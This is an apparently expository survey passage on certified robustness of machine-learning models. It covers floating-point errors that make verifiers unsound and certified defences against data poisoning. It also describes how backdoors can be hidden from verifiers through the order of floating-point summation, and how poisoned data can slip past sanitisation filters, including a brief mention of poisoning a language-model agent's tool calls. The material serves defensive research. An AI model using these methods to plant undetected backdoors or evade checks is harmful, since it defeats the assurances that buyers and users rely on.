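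Other errors are large. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although a damaging change exists at a distance of 0.8. It also exploits floating-point error to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results for an existing network, and builds other networks for which an incomplete verifier gives false results.

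Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't make a certificate sound, because rounding error grows with the number of operations. Jin and colleagues built a classifier that an attacker could still fool within its certified radius after they reduced that radius by 0.1. They recommend replacing every number in the calculation with an interval, rounding its ends outwards, and reporting the lowest possible radius. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero. Voráček and Hein's repair for smoothing runs at essentially the same speed as the unsound method when the input has fixed brightness levels, and in their tests it gave very similar certificates.

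Even a verifier that rounds carefully can be wrong about what the deployed network computes. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds up 512 ones, adds $2^{24}$ and then subtracts $2^{24}$. The result is 512. If it starts with $2^{24}$, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts $2^{24}$, the result is 0. The next number the format can store after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24}+2$, so each added 1 is lost to rounding. A verifier that follows the first order can prove that the result is 512 even though the deployed program, following the second, returns 0.

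Szász and colleagues used sums like this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected this backdoor or a second one based on the sum of 512 ones. The second backdoor never activated in the environments they tried, but a milder version activated on one graphics processor, and several verifiers missed that version too. These attacks require a maliciously built network, so they matter more to a buyer who relies on a supplier's certificate than to a developer checking an honestly trained model.

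*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) verifies the program itself. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if it follows the network's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. That order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images processed at once. One of their backdoored networks mislabelled nearly every image when a graphics processor handled them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten.

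## Certificates against poisoning

A certificate against poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce from any data set the attacker could create, whereas a certificate against evasion covers only one trained network. Nobody can train all those models, so researchers instead bound the loss that training minimises, limit how many models in an ensemble each poisoned example can affect, or track the range of possible weights through training.

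### Filtering out outliers

Steinhardt and colleagues analyse a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Their filter drops an example if it lies too far from its class average, measured either as overall distance or along the line joining the two class averages. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, but only examples in $F$, the set of those that pass the filter, have any effect.

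To explain why some data sets resist poisoning, Suya and colleagues bounded the damage using the weights from clean training. The same argument works with any other weights $\theta$. For fixed weights, the most damaging poison consists of copies of the one example in $F$ on which they do worst. For every $\theta$, therefore,

$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\lesssim\; U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;x,y),$$

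where $L_c$ is the average loss on the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the weights that make $U$ as small as possible.

Their algorithm starts with all weights at zero. At each step, it finds the example in $F$ with the highest loss, adds it to a list, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that example. After $\epsilon n$ steps, the smallest $U$ it has met is the upper bound, and the list is itself an attack. The training loss under this attack falls short of the bound by at most the average regret of the rule that adjusts the weights, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. (Regret has much the same meaning here as in the bandit problems.)

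The approximate sign reflects the two earlier assumptions, that the clean data set is large and that the filter barely affects the clean data. The second assumption is needed because the calculation keeps all the clean examples, while the real filter deletes some. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

The researchers tested linear support vector machines on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. With 30% poison, the certified limit on test error was 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, and no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either. A collection of 25,000 film reviews from IMDB was much easier to attack. There, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the poison had to pass the filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct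 words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker can change an example in many ways without making it an outlier. The upper bound for the reviews was far above the error the attack caused, and the true worst case may be well above 23%.

In all of these tests, the filter knew the true class averages. A real defender has to estimate them from data that may contain the poison. When the filter used estimated averages, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attacker shifted the averages far enough to get much more harmful examples past the filter, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the photographs. The 7% bound therefore holds only if the filter knows the true averages. The calculation also needs the clean data, so the researchers recommend using it to assess defences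 during design.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters, each fitted to data that already contained the poison. With 3% poison, the error of a linear support vector machine rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. Earlier attacks not designed to evade the filters had failed against them, so testing only those attacks would have made filtering look effective.

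Filtering relies on harmful examples looking unusual, and that premise failed here, although both assumptions behind the certificate held. One of the five filters deletes an example if its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away, and an attacker can pass it by placing several poisoned examples at the same spot. Koh and colleagues prove that such clustering limits the attacker very little. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the filter is fixed and accepts a convex region for each class, two distinct points are enough to reach any weights that a more varied attack could reach. Another filter deletes examples that the trained model fits badly. To pass it, the attacker first chooses weights that fit the training data well but do badly on test data, then looks for poisoned examples that those weights also fit well.

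### Voting over separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ separate parts, train one base model on each part, and return the label with the most votes. The method doesn't try to identify poisoned data.

Levine and Feizi assign each training example to a part by a fixed calculation on that example alone, such as the sum of its pixel values, so inserting or deleting one example changes exactly one part. If the defender instead cut the list of examples into 50 equal stretches, inserting one at the top would push another across each boundary and change all 50 parts. Levine and Feizi also sort each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same data always give the same base model.

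The certificate follows by counting. Let class A win with $n_A$ votes and let class B have $n_B$. After $r$ insertions or deletions, at most $r$ parts have changed, so at most $r$ base models vote differently. Class A keeps at least $n_A - r$ votes, and B has at most $n_B + r$. If ties count against the winner, A still wins as long as $n_A - r > n_B + r$, which means

$$r \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - 1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

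The runner-up gives the smallest limit, so a limit that holds for the runner-up holds for every other class.

Suppose there are 50 parts and the vote on a photograph is 30 for "frog", 12 for "toad" and 8 for other labels. The prediction tolerates 8 inserted or deleted examples, because the vote could then be no closer than 22 to 20. A ninth could produce a tie at 21. If the vote on the same photograph is 24 to 18 with another base learner, the prediction tolerates only 2. The same proof applies to both learners, whatever their architecture, but the size of the guarantee depends on how well each one learns from a fiftieth of the data.

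An altered example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the new version may belong to a different part, so a tolerance of 8 covers 4 altered examples. For attacks that only change labels, Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part without using its label, so each flipped label affects only one part. Each base model can then also learn from all the images without their labels, which improves its votes. The table gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images provably tolerate.

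| Data set | Insertions or deletions | Label flips |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | over 500 | over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The defender doesn't need clean data to compute these tolerances. The theorem covers any two training sets that differ by at most $r$ examples, so it doesn't matter which one is poisoned. If the vote on the data the defender received tolerates 8 changes, and the attacker made no more than 8, training on the clean data would have given the same label, though that label may still be wrong. For an image with a backdoor trigger, the guarantee is that clean training would have given the same label to the image with its trigger.

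### Between the certificate and the attack

Attack benchmarks use far more poison than these certificates tolerate on photographs. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark for networks trained from scratch, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%. Under partition aggregation, the predictions for half of the test images provably stay the same after up to 9 insertions or deletions of training images, or up to 4 alterations. Between 4 and 500 altered images, the certificate gives no guarantee for a typical test image. The benchmark doesn't show that an attack would succeed against partition aggregation in that range, because it tested attacks on single networks trained on all the data.

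The certificate assumes that one bad example can switch a base model's vote to the runner-up. The vote count alone can't justify a larger tolerance, because some learner could be that fragile, such as one whose output is determined by any training example carrying a secret mark. Ordinary networks may need many more bad examples per vote. Finding out how many would require attacking the vote itself, and a failed attack would still leave the worst case unknown.

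*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies a language-model agent's calls to outside software tools against poisoning of 0.5% of the data. It also reports that splitting the data and combining the resulting models by vote lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. This suggests that voting can help beyond what the proofs cover, but the lower rate applies only to the attacks tested.

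Using more parts raises the maximum tolerance but gives each base model less data. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates only 24 changes. A defender would need at least 1,001 parts to tolerate 500 insertions, and 2,001 to tolerate 500 altered images. On CIFAR-10, 2,001 parts would give each base model about 25 images, or two or three per class. Small samples are much less of a problem with handwritten digits, which is why the MNIST tolerances are so much larger.

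Training many models needn't take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) split 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures into 3 to 16 parts and used narrower networks for smaller parts. Training 16 base models took 2.9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide network on all the data. Labelling 50,000 pictures took longer, at 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14. But a vote among 16 models can withstand at most 7 changes if ties count against the winner, a tiny number compared with 1.28 million training pictures.

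*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger tolerances than earlier methods from the same data by using each example in several base models, in a fixed pattern. There may be little room for further improvement, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures a limit that would make voting close to optimal with the right base learner. A later section discusses that conjecture.

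### Enclosing all reachable weights

*Abstract gradient training* analyses the ordinary gradient-based training that partition aggregation replaces. It computes bounds on the weights that any permitted poison could produce. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by extending bound propagation from a network's inputs to its weights.

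The method keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every weight. At the start of training, the two are equal. For each batch of examples, it calculates the range of gradients that each example could produce if the weights lay anywhere within their current limits. This allows for poison in earlier batches. It then calculates a wider range for each example in case the attacker has altered that example too. If the attacker may alter $n$ examples per batch, the method uses the wider range for the $n$ examples where it makes the most difference. Averaging over the batch gives a lowest gradient $g_L$ and a highest gradient $g_U$ for each weight, and with step size $\alpha$ the limits become

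$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, g_L.$$

At the end of training, these limits enclose every set of weights the attacker could have produced. The method certifies a prediction if the correct class has the highest score for all weights within the limits. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the defender must also cap the size of each example's gradient during training, because otherwise one example could move the weights by any amount.

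The update rule shows why the limits can be very loose. Each step changes the distance between the limits from $\theta_U - \theta_L$ to $\theta_U - \theta_L + \alpha(g_U - g_L)$, so the distance never shrinks, although real training often corrects an early disturbance. For example, a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ has the gradient $w-y$. Poison in the first batch could move the weight anywhere within a range of width 0.001. If all later data are clean and the step size is 0.1, each real training step multiplies the width by 0.9, which leaves about 0.00000003 after 100 steps. The interval calculation instead multiplies the width by 1.1 at each step, which gives about 14 after 100 steps. This growth is another case of the dependency problem, because the rule combines the lowest weight with a gradient that only the highest weight could produce.

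The guarantees are also loose because the method picks the worst $n$ examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Larger batches help because $n$ bad examples have less influence on the average. Wider and deeper networks generally gave weaker guarantees in their tests.

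Their most informative experiment used retinal scans. They first trained a small network (two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units) to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out scans of drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then retrained only the final dense part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, so up to that point training on the suspect scans was provably better than leaving them out. The researchers also certified limits on the error of a larger network that predicts steering angles from road images, again retraining only its dense layers.

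The method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, it never certified more than partition aggregation did, which used 3,000 base models. Its advantage is that the guarantee applies to one ordinary model.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, apply the framework to two further problems: bounding how a model would behave if some people's data were deleted, and limiting what its predictions reveal about any one person's data. They also describe training as a set of equations with yes-or-no variables, which avoids the loose intervals but is much harder to solve. The number of these variables grows with the product of the number of units, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with two layers of 50 units, trained for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples, needs about a million.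 The paper therefore proposes compromises, such as letting the variables take fractional values or solving a few training steps at a time, which keep the bounds valid but make them looser than the exact ones.

### Exact certification

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, solve the full set of equations for very small problems. They put the attacker's choices, every training step and the predictions on the test set into one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker has changed it, and other variables record which ReLU units are on.

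While the solver runs, it maintains a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case damage. Every solution it finds is a real attack, so the most damaging one so far gives the lower bound. The upper bound is a certificate, even if the solver runs out of time. If the bounds meet, this proves that no permitted attack does more damage than the best one found.

The method is sound and complete when the starting weights and the order of training examples are fixed, and each poisoned example replaces the original at the same position in that order. The result is therefore exact for a single random seed, and another seed could have a different worst case. Arbitrary replacement examples must also come from a bounded region.

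All the experiments used a single-layer linear model and at most one hour of computation per problem. On an artificial data set of two interlocking half-moons, with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver found the exact worst case only for up to 5 flipped labels. For 6 or more, it still produced a valid upper bound. There are 75 million ways to flip 5 labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to flip 6. The largest problem was a regression on 320 diabetes patients in which the attacker could shift 50 of the target values. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

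Earlier methods for bounding training, including abstract gradient training with intervals, certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting of this study. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the study's data sets being smaller than those in the earlier work. The exact results show that a model with a certified accuracy of 0% is not necessarily fragile. Similarly, De Palma's adversarially trained network was almost impossible to certify against evasion but kept 73% accuracy under attack.

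### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing also works against poisoning if the defender randomises the training set as well as the test input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, draw a random sample of the training examples, called a bag, and add noise to its images and, if needed, its labels. They train a model on the noisy bag, apply it to a noisy copy of the test image and record the label it predicts. They repeat this thousands of times and count each recorded label as a vote.

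An attacker who changes the training data also changes the probability of each noisy bag. An *f-divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it has the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ and the ratio compares the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same outcome. If no permitted attack can make the divergence large, no attack can change the vote much. The simplest case is *total variation*, with $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$. If it is at most $\tau$, the attacker can lower the winner's share of the vote by at most $\tau$ and raise a rival's by at most $\tau$, so the label is safe when the winner leads by more than $2\tau$.

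Suppose the attacker may alter $m$ of $n$ training images, each by a change of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, but may not touch labels or test images. If a bag of $k$ images drawn with replacement contains $s$ altered ones, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy bags have a total variation of at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon\sqrt{s}/2\sigma)-1$. Averaging over $s$ gives

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ altered images in the bag}]\,\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

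With bags of 30 images, 1% of the data altered, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, $\tau$ is about 0.18, so the winner needs a lead of 37 percentage points. Without noise, we would have to assume that every bag with an altered image is lost, which is 26% of bags, so the winner would need a lead of 52 points. With $\varepsilon=2$, the required lead with noise rises to 50 points, so the noise barely helps. Rose and Oprea also found on MNIST that their certificates at $\varepsilon=2$ were nearly the same as those for random bags without noise.

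A backdoor attacker can also alter the test image. The certificate covers this by replacing $\varepsilon^2 s$ with $\varepsilon^2 s + \varepsilon_{\text{te}}^2$ inside the square root, where $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ limits the change to the test image. In practice, the method uses sharper divergences than total variation, and it also works for other kinds of noise and limits on the attacker. For telling 1s from 7s, with $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{te}}=1$, it certified more than 45% of test images when the attacker could alter 2% of the training data. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. Bagging helps because the total change to the training data grows with the number of altered images, but a small bag contains few of them.

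Label noise improved on plain bags only for tasks with two classes, because a wrong label harms learning more than a slightly noisy image does. The framework covers replaced examples but not inserted or deleted ones. It also requires training many models, 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence because the vote is estimated from a sample.

### Several test inputs at once

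Most of these methods certify each test image separately, as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned data set for each one. A real attacker has to use the same poison for all of them. Counting separately certified images therefore gives a valid lower bound on accuracy under attack, but it may be too pessimistic.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose partition aggregation uses five parts and classifies three images correctly, each by three votes to two.

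| Image | Parts that vote for the correct label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 |

One inserted example can change one part, and changing the right part can overturn the vote on any single image, so no image has a certificate on its own. But no part votes correctly on all three images, so whichever part the attacker changes, at least one image keeps its three correct votes. A *collective* certificate can therefore guarantee an accuracy of one in three, while separate certificates guarantee zero.

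Wang and Feizi mention Hash Bagging, a voting method that aims to improve this kind of joint guarantee. Exact certification by mixed-integer programming gives a joint guarantee automatically when the objective counts errors over the whole test set, as in the half-moons experiment. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound also allows the attacker only one poisoned data set, since it limits the average error directly, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any particular image.

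### The methods compared

The table lists the learners each method covers in principle. The experiments were often narrower.

| Method | What the attacker may corrupt | Learner covered | Complete? | Largest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter with a loss bound (Steinhardt and colleagues) | added examples, up to a fraction of the clean data | outlier removal, then a classifier with a convex margin loss | no, and the bound is approximate | 25,000 film reviews, linear classifier |
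| Partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi) | any inserted or deleted examples, up to a set number | a vote over any deterministic base learner | no | 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, 16 parts (Wang and Feizi) |
| Abstract gradient training (Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) | a set number of examples per batch | models trained with gradient steps, with capped gradients if changes are unlimited | no | steering network with four convolutional layers, retraining only the dense layers |
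| Mixed-integer programming (Sosnin and colleagues, 2026) | a set number of altered or replaced examples | gradient training of ReLU networks with one fixed seed | yes, if the solver finishes | 320 training examples, one linear layer |
| f-divergence smoothing (Rose and Oprea) | a set number of replaced examples, plus the test input | a vote over any base learner trained on noisy bags | no, and the certificate is probabilistic | 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10 |

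## Limits that hold for every learning algorithm

Each certificate in the previous two sections applies to a particular network or training method. Other theorems prove that all learners in a broad class share a weakness, whatever their architecture. These theorems limit what any certificate for those learners can guarantee.

### Concentration of measure

Many of these theorems rely on *concentration of measure*, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, any set whose probability isn't extremely small is close to nearly every point.

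Suppose we toss a fair coin 10,000 times. About half of all possible sequences have at least 5,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so about 98% of sequences have at least 4,900. Changing at most 100 tosses, or 1% of them, is enough to bring any of these sequences to at least 5,000 heads.

Something similar is true of every set of sequences, however irregular. If a set has probability $q$ among sequences of $n$ independent draws, the share of sequences within $b$ changes of it is at least

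$$1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{q}.$$

For any set of 10,000-draw sequences with probability one half, changing at most 200 draws is enough to reach the set from at least 96% of sequences. Each draw could be a coin toss, a pixel value or a whole training example.

### Errors near almost every input

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to evasion. Take any classifier with a 1% error rate, and suppose the space is so concentrated that more than 99% of inputs lie within a distance $b$ of any set containing half of them.

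Consider the inputs that are farther than $b$ from every error. If they made up half or more of all inputs, more than 99% of inputs would lie within $b$ of them, including some of the errors. But no error is that close to them, so they make up less than half. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within $b$ of an error, and by the same property more than 99% lie within $2b$ of one. The argument uses nothing about the classifier except its error rate.

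If each input consists of $n$ independent standard normal values, we can calculate the distances exactly. Errors are hardest to reach when they fill one side of a flat boundary, as in the proof of randomised smoothing. With a 1% error rate, at least half of the inputs then lie within a Euclidean distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on $n$, but the typical length of an input is $\sqrt n$. A distance of 4.65 is nearly half the typical length of 10 for an input with 100 values, but only about 1% of the typical length of 388 for a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 colour values.

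Randomised smoothing has small certified radii for a similar reason. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to such an image has a typical length of 194, but its standard deviation in any one direction, including the direction of an attacker's change, is only 0.5. The certified radius is a small multiple of 0.5, however many pixels the image has.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the classifier must already make errors, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. Second, an altered input only counts as an error if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself. Suppose the task is to say whether a sequence of coin tosses contains at least 5,000 heads. A few hundred changes can move nearly any sequence across that line, but they also change the correct answer, so a perfect classifier still makes no mistake. (Most evasion tests on images instead compare the prediction with the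 original label. The two definitions agree when the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.)

### Whether photographs are concentrated

The theorem also requires the inputs to come from a concentrated space. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many examples, including points on a sphere, points in a cube and random permutations, but leave open whether photographs are another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs depend strongly on each other, and photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images.

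*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes a way to estimate concentration from samples and applies it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, the best robust models of the time had much higher robust error than the estimated concentration makes unavoidable. Concentration therefore doesn't explain most of their errors under attack, and better classifiers may be possible. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the link between concentration and robustness to study *intrinsic robustness*, the highest robustness that any imperfect classifier could achieve on a given problem.

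The objection about photographs has a partial answer. If a smooth function turned Gaussian noise into realistic images, a small change to the noise would make only a small change to the image, and the limit for Gaussian inputs would carry over. The smoother the function, the stricter the limit would be. If a change to the noise can produce a change ten times as large in the image, the distance of 4.65 becomes 46.5, which may be too large for the limit to matter.

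### Replacing about $\sqrt m$ training examples

For poisoning, the "point" in the space is the whole training set, and a change replaces one of its $m$ examples. The theorem requires the examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution, but this can be any distribution. For example, the pixels within a photograph can depend on each other in any way.

Fix a deterministic learner and one test input. Some training sets lead the learner to mislabel that input. Let $q$ be the probability of drawing such a set when nobody attacks. By the formula for concentration, an attacker who may replace

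$$\sqrt{m \ln\frac{1}{q\gamma}}$$

examples can raise the chance of a mistake from $q$ to at least $1-\gamma$. With 10,000 examples, about 303 replacements raise it from 1% to 99%. All the replacements can carry correct labels, because the attacker is only swapping one clean training set for another that could have occurred by chance.

The theorem gives a limit only if the learner has some chance $q$ of making the mistake when trained on clean data. Otherwise, no nearby training set leads to the mistake, so the attacker has none to reach. But $q$ can be very small, because it appears only inside a logarithm. If $q$ is one in a million, the attacker needs about 429 replacements instead of 303. The bound becomes uninformative only when $q$ is so small that the formula exceeds $m$.

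The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 10,000 examples come from 100 independent websites, with 100 closely related examples from each, we have to treat each site's contribution as one draw. The attacker then needs to replace about 30 sites' contributions, or 3,000 examples. If the mistake depends on the random seed used in training and not on the data, replacing data may not make it more likely, but the theorem applies again once the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it.

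The same argument applies to any other bad outcome that depends on the training set, such as a model whose error rate exceeds 5%. But an attacker could make that outcome almost certain by raising the error rate only slightly, for example from 4.9% to 5.1%. The theorem is therefore compatible with defences that limit how much poisoning can raise the error rate.

### An attack with a running time

The theorem guarantees that damaging training sets exist nearby, but finding one could be as hard as guessing an encryption key. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) ask whether defenders could rely on this difficulty. They give an attack that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

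One version attacks the learner's *confidence*, the probability that it produces a model with an error rate below a chosen threshold. If the confidence is $\rho$ without an attack and the attacker wants to reduce it to $\mu$, the average number of examples to replace is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho}\sqrt{m \ln\frac{2}{\mu}}.$$

For $m=10{,}000$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\mu=0.01$, this is $4 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 5.30}$, or about 921 examples. (For technical reasons, the attack allows the threshold itself to fall by 1%.)

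The attacker goes through the training examples in order. For each one, they complete the training set at random many times and run the learner on each version to estimate the chance that training will end badly. In this case, they replace an example only if some other example would raise that chance by at least about 0.11 percentage points, or if the original would lower it by at least that much.

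Each replacement makes a bad outcome more likely than keeping the original example would, which limits how many replacements the attacker needs. The examples the attacker keeps shift the chance up or down by small amounts that mostly cancel. The attacker must be able to run the learner, draw new examples and label them correctly, but doesn't need to know how the learner works or which examples will come later.

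Polynomial time can still be far too long. At the accuracy the proof requires, this example would take more than $10^{28}$ training runs. A real attacker could use much rougher estimates but would lose the guarantee of success.

The bound can also be uninformative. To raise the chance of one chosen mistake from 1% to 99%, the corresponding formula gives about 46,000 replacements, more than four times the number of training examples. When the chance starts at 1%, it can fall to zero in steps too small for the attacker to react to.

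*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solved this problem by measuring relative changes. Its attacker treats a fall from 1% to 0.5% the same as one from 50% to 25%. The attack still runs in polynomial time, and the number of replacements it needs is larger than the number in the existence proof by only a constant factor. The table compares the results for 10,000 training examples and a target of at least 99%. The last column gives results for an idealised attacker who knows every probability exactly, derived from an inequality in the proof.

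| Chance of the bad outcome without an attack | Existence proof, maximum | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, average | Etesami and colleagues, idealised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 921 | 118 |
| 10% | 263 | 4,604 | 215 |
| 1% | 303 | more than 10,000 | 303 |
| One in a million | 429 | more than 10,000 | 526 |

Although these attacks are impractical, they still matter for guarantees, because a single damaging training set within the attacker's budget refutes a guarantee even if nobody can find that set. Proving that such a set exists is much less useful for predicting what real attackers will do next year.

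Etesami and colleagues also construct problems where a successful change exists within the attacker's budget but is hard to find. They prove that attackers who can only test whether a candidate succeeds need exponentially many tests if they test only candidates within the budget. Their own attack avoids this by also testing candidates far outside the budget to learn how much each change influences the outcome. The result doesn't cover attackers who use gradients, but it shows that a long unsuccessful search among permitted changes can be very weak evidence that none would work.

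### The lethal dose conjecture

The concentration theorems need a learner that sometimes fails on clean data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit without that condition. For a given test input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can predict the label reliably. According to the conjecture, no learner trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about

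$$\frac{N}{n}$$

inserted or removed examples. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the prediction no better than a random guess. The attacker's budget is an average over training sets.

With $N=50{,}000$ and $n=500$, the limit is about 100 poisoned examples, or 0.2% of the data. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so the true figure might be 30 or 300. The intuition is that if 100 of the 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500 contains one of them on average. A learner that needs 500 examples to learn the task therefore can't count on its sample to contain no poisoned examples.

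The paper proves this for two simple kinds of problem. In the first, the learner has to memorise the labels of unrelated inputs. If there are 500 inputs, it needs on the order of 500 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular one. With 50,000 examples, each input appears about 100 times, so an attacker can control the learner's prediction for any one input by changing its roughly 100 copies.

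In the second case, the inputs already fall into perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. With ten groups, it needs on the order of ten examples, and the limit is about a tenth of the data, or 5,000 examples out of 50,000. Both proofs exclude learners that ignore their training data, because a program that always answers "cat" is immune to poisoning and still correct on every cat.

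The general argument concerns two possible data distributions that require different labels for the same input. If their total variation distance is $\delta$, a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing an average of $\delta N$ out of $N$ examples. This would prove the conjecture if $1/\delta$ examples were always enough, but some problems need many more.

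A simple case shows that the formal conjecture can't hold with the same constant for every problem. Suppose an input has the right label in 51% of examples and the wrong one in 49%. A majority-vote learner needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90% of the time. With a million examples, $N/n$ is about 244, but the right label leads by about 20,000, so an attacker has to make nearly 10,000 changes on average to reduce the learner's accuracy to one half. As the labels become noisier, the ratio of required changes to $N/n$ grows without limit.

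The paper's third proof, for classes shaped like bell curves, has the same weakness. It shows that learners need at least a minimum number of clean examples, but the conjecture also requires that they don't need many more than that. Suya and colleagues describe the conjecture as rigorously proved for the first two problems. They also note that the conjecture applies to one test input at a time, so adding up the separate limits may exaggerate the damage a single poisoned data set can do to overall accuracy.

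### What the conjecture implies for partition aggregation

If the conjecture held, partition aggregation, which trains models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, would be close to optimal. Splitting 50,000 examples into parts of 500 gives 100 votes. If the right label leads by 60 votes, the prediction tolerates 29 insertions or deletions, compared with a limit of about 100. Combining the votes better could improve this only by a constant factor. Larger gains would require base learners that need less data.

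*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tests this by giving the base learners stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, they reached about the same accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could split the training set into twice as many parts, and the number of poisoned examples tolerated roughly doubled. On German traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third of the data, and the number tolerated more than tripled. The certified accuracy stayed similar in both cases. These gains follow from the way votes are counted, so they don't depend on whether the conjecture is true.

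A defence based on nearest neighbours had seemed to contradict the conjecture, because it tolerated far more poison than partition aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images using hand-designed features, which contained prior information that the other base learners lacked. When partition aggregation used a base learner with the same features, it tolerated a similar amount of poison. A fair comparison of two defences therefore has to account for the prior information built into each learner.

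### What a guarantee can't promise

The concentration theorem also limits poisoning certificates. Suppose a deterministic learner trains on 10,000 independent examples and, when the data is clean, mislabels a certain image 1% of the time. Then at most 1% of clean training sets can have a valid certificate that the image keeps its correct label after any 304 examples are replaced. Changing the architecture cannot improve this limit unless it also makes the mistake rarer on clean data.

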